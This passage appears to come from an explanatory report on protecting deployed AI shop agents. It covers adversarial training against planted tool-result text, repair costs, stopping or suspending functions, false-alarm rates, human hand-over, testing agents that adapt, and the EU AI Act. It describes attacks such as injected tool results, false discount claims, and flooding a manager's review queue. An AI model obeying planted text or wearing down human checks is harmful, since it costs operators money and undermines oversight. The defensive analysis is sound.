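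Developers can do more of this work before release. *CoER* (2026) trains a tool-using agent against an attacker that plants text in the tools' results. Within a run, the attacker can see how the agent responded to earlier text and adjust what it plants next. Both sides' histories reset between runs, so only what they learn through training lasts.

### Losses while the agent waits

Peng and colleagues note that repair after the fact works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage. It comes too late if the agent has already revealed a private key.

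For smaller losses, the speed of the repair matters most. Suppose 200 shops run the same agent, and customers in each shop make five false discount claims a day, each costing $20. The chain loses $20,000 a day, which comes to about $4,200 if the repair takes five hours and $60,000 if it takes three days.

Suppose each shop's agent could instead learn to reject the claim after three losses. At five claims a day, that would take 14.4 hours and cost the chain $12,000. A central repair is cheaper if it arrives within 14.4 hours. A flaw shared by many identical copies is expensive, but it is also easier to find, because the developers can see 1,000 false claims a day while each shop sees five. One repair then protects every shop, including any that haven't been cheated yet.

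### Stopping and handing over

The operator can limit the losses by stopping the agent until the repair is ready. Let a be what an attack costs per hour, s what stopping costs per hour, and q the probability that an alarm is real. Stopping is worthwhile if

q · a > s.

Suppose an attack costs $100 an hour and closing the shop costs $30 an hour. The operator should close it only if the alarm has more than a 30% chance of being real. If suspending discounts would stop the attack just as well and costs $3 an hour, the threshold falls to 3%.

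Even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.1% of honest sessions, only about 9% of its alarms will be real. So the operator should suspend discounts after an alarm but keep the shop open.

An attacker may also trigger a stop on purpose. A rival who can set off the alarm could cost the shop $30 an hour without stealing anything. Closing only the suspicious account avoids this problem because attackers lock out only themselves, but they can open new accounts. For this reason, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' detector compares each query with queries from all accounts. An honest user whose image resembles an attacker's may then get a wrong answer, and an attacker could presumably cause this deliberately. Suspending only the function under attack limits the harm from false alarms,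 whether deliberate or accidental.

Handing the task to a person can keep the shop running, but somebody has to know when to do it. In Go, an amateur could save KataGo's ring by taking over for a few moves. Tseng and colleagues use this idea to define one kind of robustness. A program lacks it if a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and consistently get a much better result. The definition assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning could not replace that observer, because the estimate usually falls too late.

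A shop can use a rule instead, such as sending every discount above $50 to the manager. This kind of check stopped the orders for $5 MacBooks at Andon Labs. But attackers can use up the manager's time. If the manager can review 40 requests a day and attackers send 400, honest customers will wait, or the manager will start approving requests without reading them properly. Limiting how many requests each customer can send would help, but only if customers can't easily open new accounts.

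### Testing an agent that keeps changing

If an agent doesn't change after release, its test results still apply to it. For example, if it handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of cases like those. But if the agent learns from its customers, that result applies only to the agent as it was before its first customer.

Developers can test the agent after only some of the experiences it might have. If ten events can each push the agent's behaviour in one of two directions, there are 1,024 possible histories, and with 30 events there are over a billion. Testing a random sample would show roughly how the agent behaves after ordinary experiences, but an attacker can choose the events and look for a history that makes the agent fail. The tests therefore need opponents that train against the agent over whole episodes,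 including while it adapts.

A language-model agent with fixed weights has a milder form of this problem because its context changes how it behaves. Clearing the context returns the agent to the state its developers tested, which is a good reason to reset it even if no one has noticed an attack.

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* that fixed agents are also vulnerable, because a frozen model gives attackers a stable target to search. Repairing the agent changes that target, but each repair creates a new agent that needs its own tests. Those tests must also cover ordinary work, because a repair can damage abilities unrelated to the exploit. This seems to have happened to KataGo, whose repaired version lost 66% of its games against the original.

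Losses continue while developers test a repair thoroughly. A shop can limit these losses by repairing the agent in two stages. It could suspend discounts within minutes, because a restriction that only removes an option needs little testing. The developers could then take a week to test a better discount policy.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for systems that keep learning after sale, but only if they are "high-risk". That category includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It probably excludes an agent that only sells snacks. If a shop in the EU used an agent that also decided which workers to dismiss, as Luna did in San Francisco, that agent would probably be high-risk.

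Under the EU AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes that a system learns after sale don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original assessment. This favours adaptation within known limits, such as switching between policies that the developer has already tested. An agent that could rewrite its own rules in response to anything a customer said would be much harder to describe in advance.

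Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of a system's biased outputs feeding back into its later inputs, and to take appropriate measures against data poisoning. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first substantive amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

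The scope of the rules on continued learning is also unclear. An agent that updates its weights on customers' messages clearly keeps learning after sale. The Act doesn't specify whether saving notes about those customers also counts as learning if the agent's weights are fixed, though the notes may change its behaviour just as much.
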